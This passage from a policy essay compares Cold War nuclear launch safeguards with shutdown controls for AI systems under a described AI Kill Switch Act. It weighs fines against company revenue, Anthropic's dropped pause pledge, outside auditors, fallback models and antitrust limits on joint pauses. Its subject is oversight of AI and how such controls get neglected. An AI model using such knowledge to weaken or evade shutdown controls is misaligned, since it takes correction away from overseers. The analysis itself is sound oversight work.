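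Commanders accept a delay more readily when they lose little by waiting. In the 1990s, a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over a radio station used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. Blair writes that the Air Force gave its Minuteman crews no such rule, because they could lose their missiles if they waited during a surprise attack.

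### What a stop costs an AI company

An AI company has customers who depend on continuous service. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. Customers who lose a service may move to a competitor and stay there, and competitors can use a pause to catch up in research. Unless a government steps in, the company itself decides whether a stop is needed, although it has a great deal to lose from one.

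Military organizations have also judged the safety of their own systems generously. Blair notes that in 1962 the Air Force called the Minuteman's safety perfect. A crew manual from the same year warned that after one type of alarm, about half the conditions for a launch had already been met.

The top fine under the AI Kill Switch Act is $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The quarter had 92 days, so

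$17 billion ÷ 92 = about $185 million a day

The maximum fine would therefore be about 11 percent of the company's daily revenue.

This is only a rough guide to whether the company would obey. Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. A company that stops a system also saves the cost of running it and still earns money from its other systems. Suppose that the system brings in half of the company's revenue and that stopping it saves 60 cents for every dollar of lost revenue. The company would then lose

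$185 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = $37 million a day

That is still almost twice the fine. But if the system brought in only a fifth of the revenue, the loss would be about $15 million a day, and obeying would be cheaper than paying the fine.

The calculation leaves out customers who never come back, so it understates the cost of stopping. It also leaves out the lawsuits and lost trust a company would face if it openly defied an emergency order, which could cost far more than the fine. In June, Anthropic suspended its two new models as soon as the export order arrived, although it thought the order was a mistake. Companies evidently don't decide whether to obey just by comparing a fine with lost sales.

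Quiet neglect is more likely than open defiance, as it was with the locks in Europe. A company might put off testing its shutdown controls or decide that a borderline incident does not need reporting. The $2 million maximum fine for an ordinary violation is about 1 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. A fixed fine also matters less as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, so the $20 million fine would have been about 16 percent of a day's revenue one quarter earlier.

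### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe because the least careful would set the pace.

Critics replied in November with a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision. The Next Web covered the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). It had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the organizers' newsletter, *AISN #86*.

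Anthropic is right that its pause would not stop its competitors. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. The argument also depends on the company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals, a belief it has a financial interest in holding. Unlike Eisenhower, Anthropic changed its policy in public, so outsiders could object. They could not prevent the change, however, and a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive.

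### Outsiders with and without a vote

One remedy is to assign someone whom the control does not burden to check that it works. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, reviewed the safety rules that the armed services proposed for each nuclear weapon. Before agreeing to them, it usually sent a team, including a member from Sandia, to watch the troops at work.

Stevens recounts that the commission and the Pentagon never settled whether the Pentagon needed the commission's agreement or only had to consult it. The defense secretary could also approve temporary rules without the commission's agreement if military needs were pressing. By 1968 the visits had nearly stopped.

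Stevens arranged another visit in 1978, after the Energy Department had taken over the commission's role, to discuss the Air Force's plan to bypass a strong link in the B61 bombs on its F-4 fighters. Sandia had objected because faults in F-4s had sent stray voltages into bombs several times, and one had operated a safety component. The department's weapons office was apparently offended and told Sandia to send future comments through a local office, which had already approved the temporary rules.

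The visiting team recommended approval. Sandia's representative thought the Air Force could meet its schedule without bypassing the device so early, but Sandia did not take the dispute further, partly because the F-4 was about to lose this role. The bypass went ahead even though the inspectors had seen the problem for themselves and understood it.

Inspectors also need access to documents. Blair writes that for most of the Cold War, even the senior civilians responsible for nuclear war plans could not examine the "black book" of options from which a President would choose. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, finally insisted on seeing it.

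Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check for. The companies could also be reluctant to hire strict auditors. The auditors' reports will matter most if a regulator sees them and can act on them.

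A stronger approach is to give an outsider part of the control. The U.S. Air Force says that the National Security Agency and Strategic Command now supply the codes for enabling and launching the Minuteman III. A missile unit therefore cannot replace inconvenient codes with easier ones.

### Making a stop cheaper

Regular drills would make neglect of shutdown controls harder to hide. Weapon crews could practise with training codes, but an AI company cannot rehearse a shutdown harmlessly if shutting down its service cuts off every customer.

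Drills would be easier to hold if customers had a fallback, such as an older model or another company's service. The provider could switch them over for an hour and see what broke. McEachran advises organizations to have a plan for a shutdown, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists such fallbacks among its graduated measures.

A fallback also reduces the temptation to delay a real stop. In the example above, the company lost $37 million a day by stopping its main system. If an older model kept four-fifths of that income, the loss would fall to about $7 million a day, well below the maximum fine. A mistaken stop would also do less harm, so officials could act on weaker evidence. But an older model may share the fault that led to the stop, and a company has little reason to help its customers prepare to switch to a competitor.

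Common standards could keep careless companies from undercutting careful ones. McEachran reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.

Companies could also agree to pause together, which would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,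 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

The antitrust objection is serious because leading companies could use a joint pause to keep prices high or hold back newcomers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify that companies may share warnings about a dangerous fault or agree on how to test a shutdown. For an actual pause, a law that bound every developer would be safer, because companies could obey it without making a deal among themselves.
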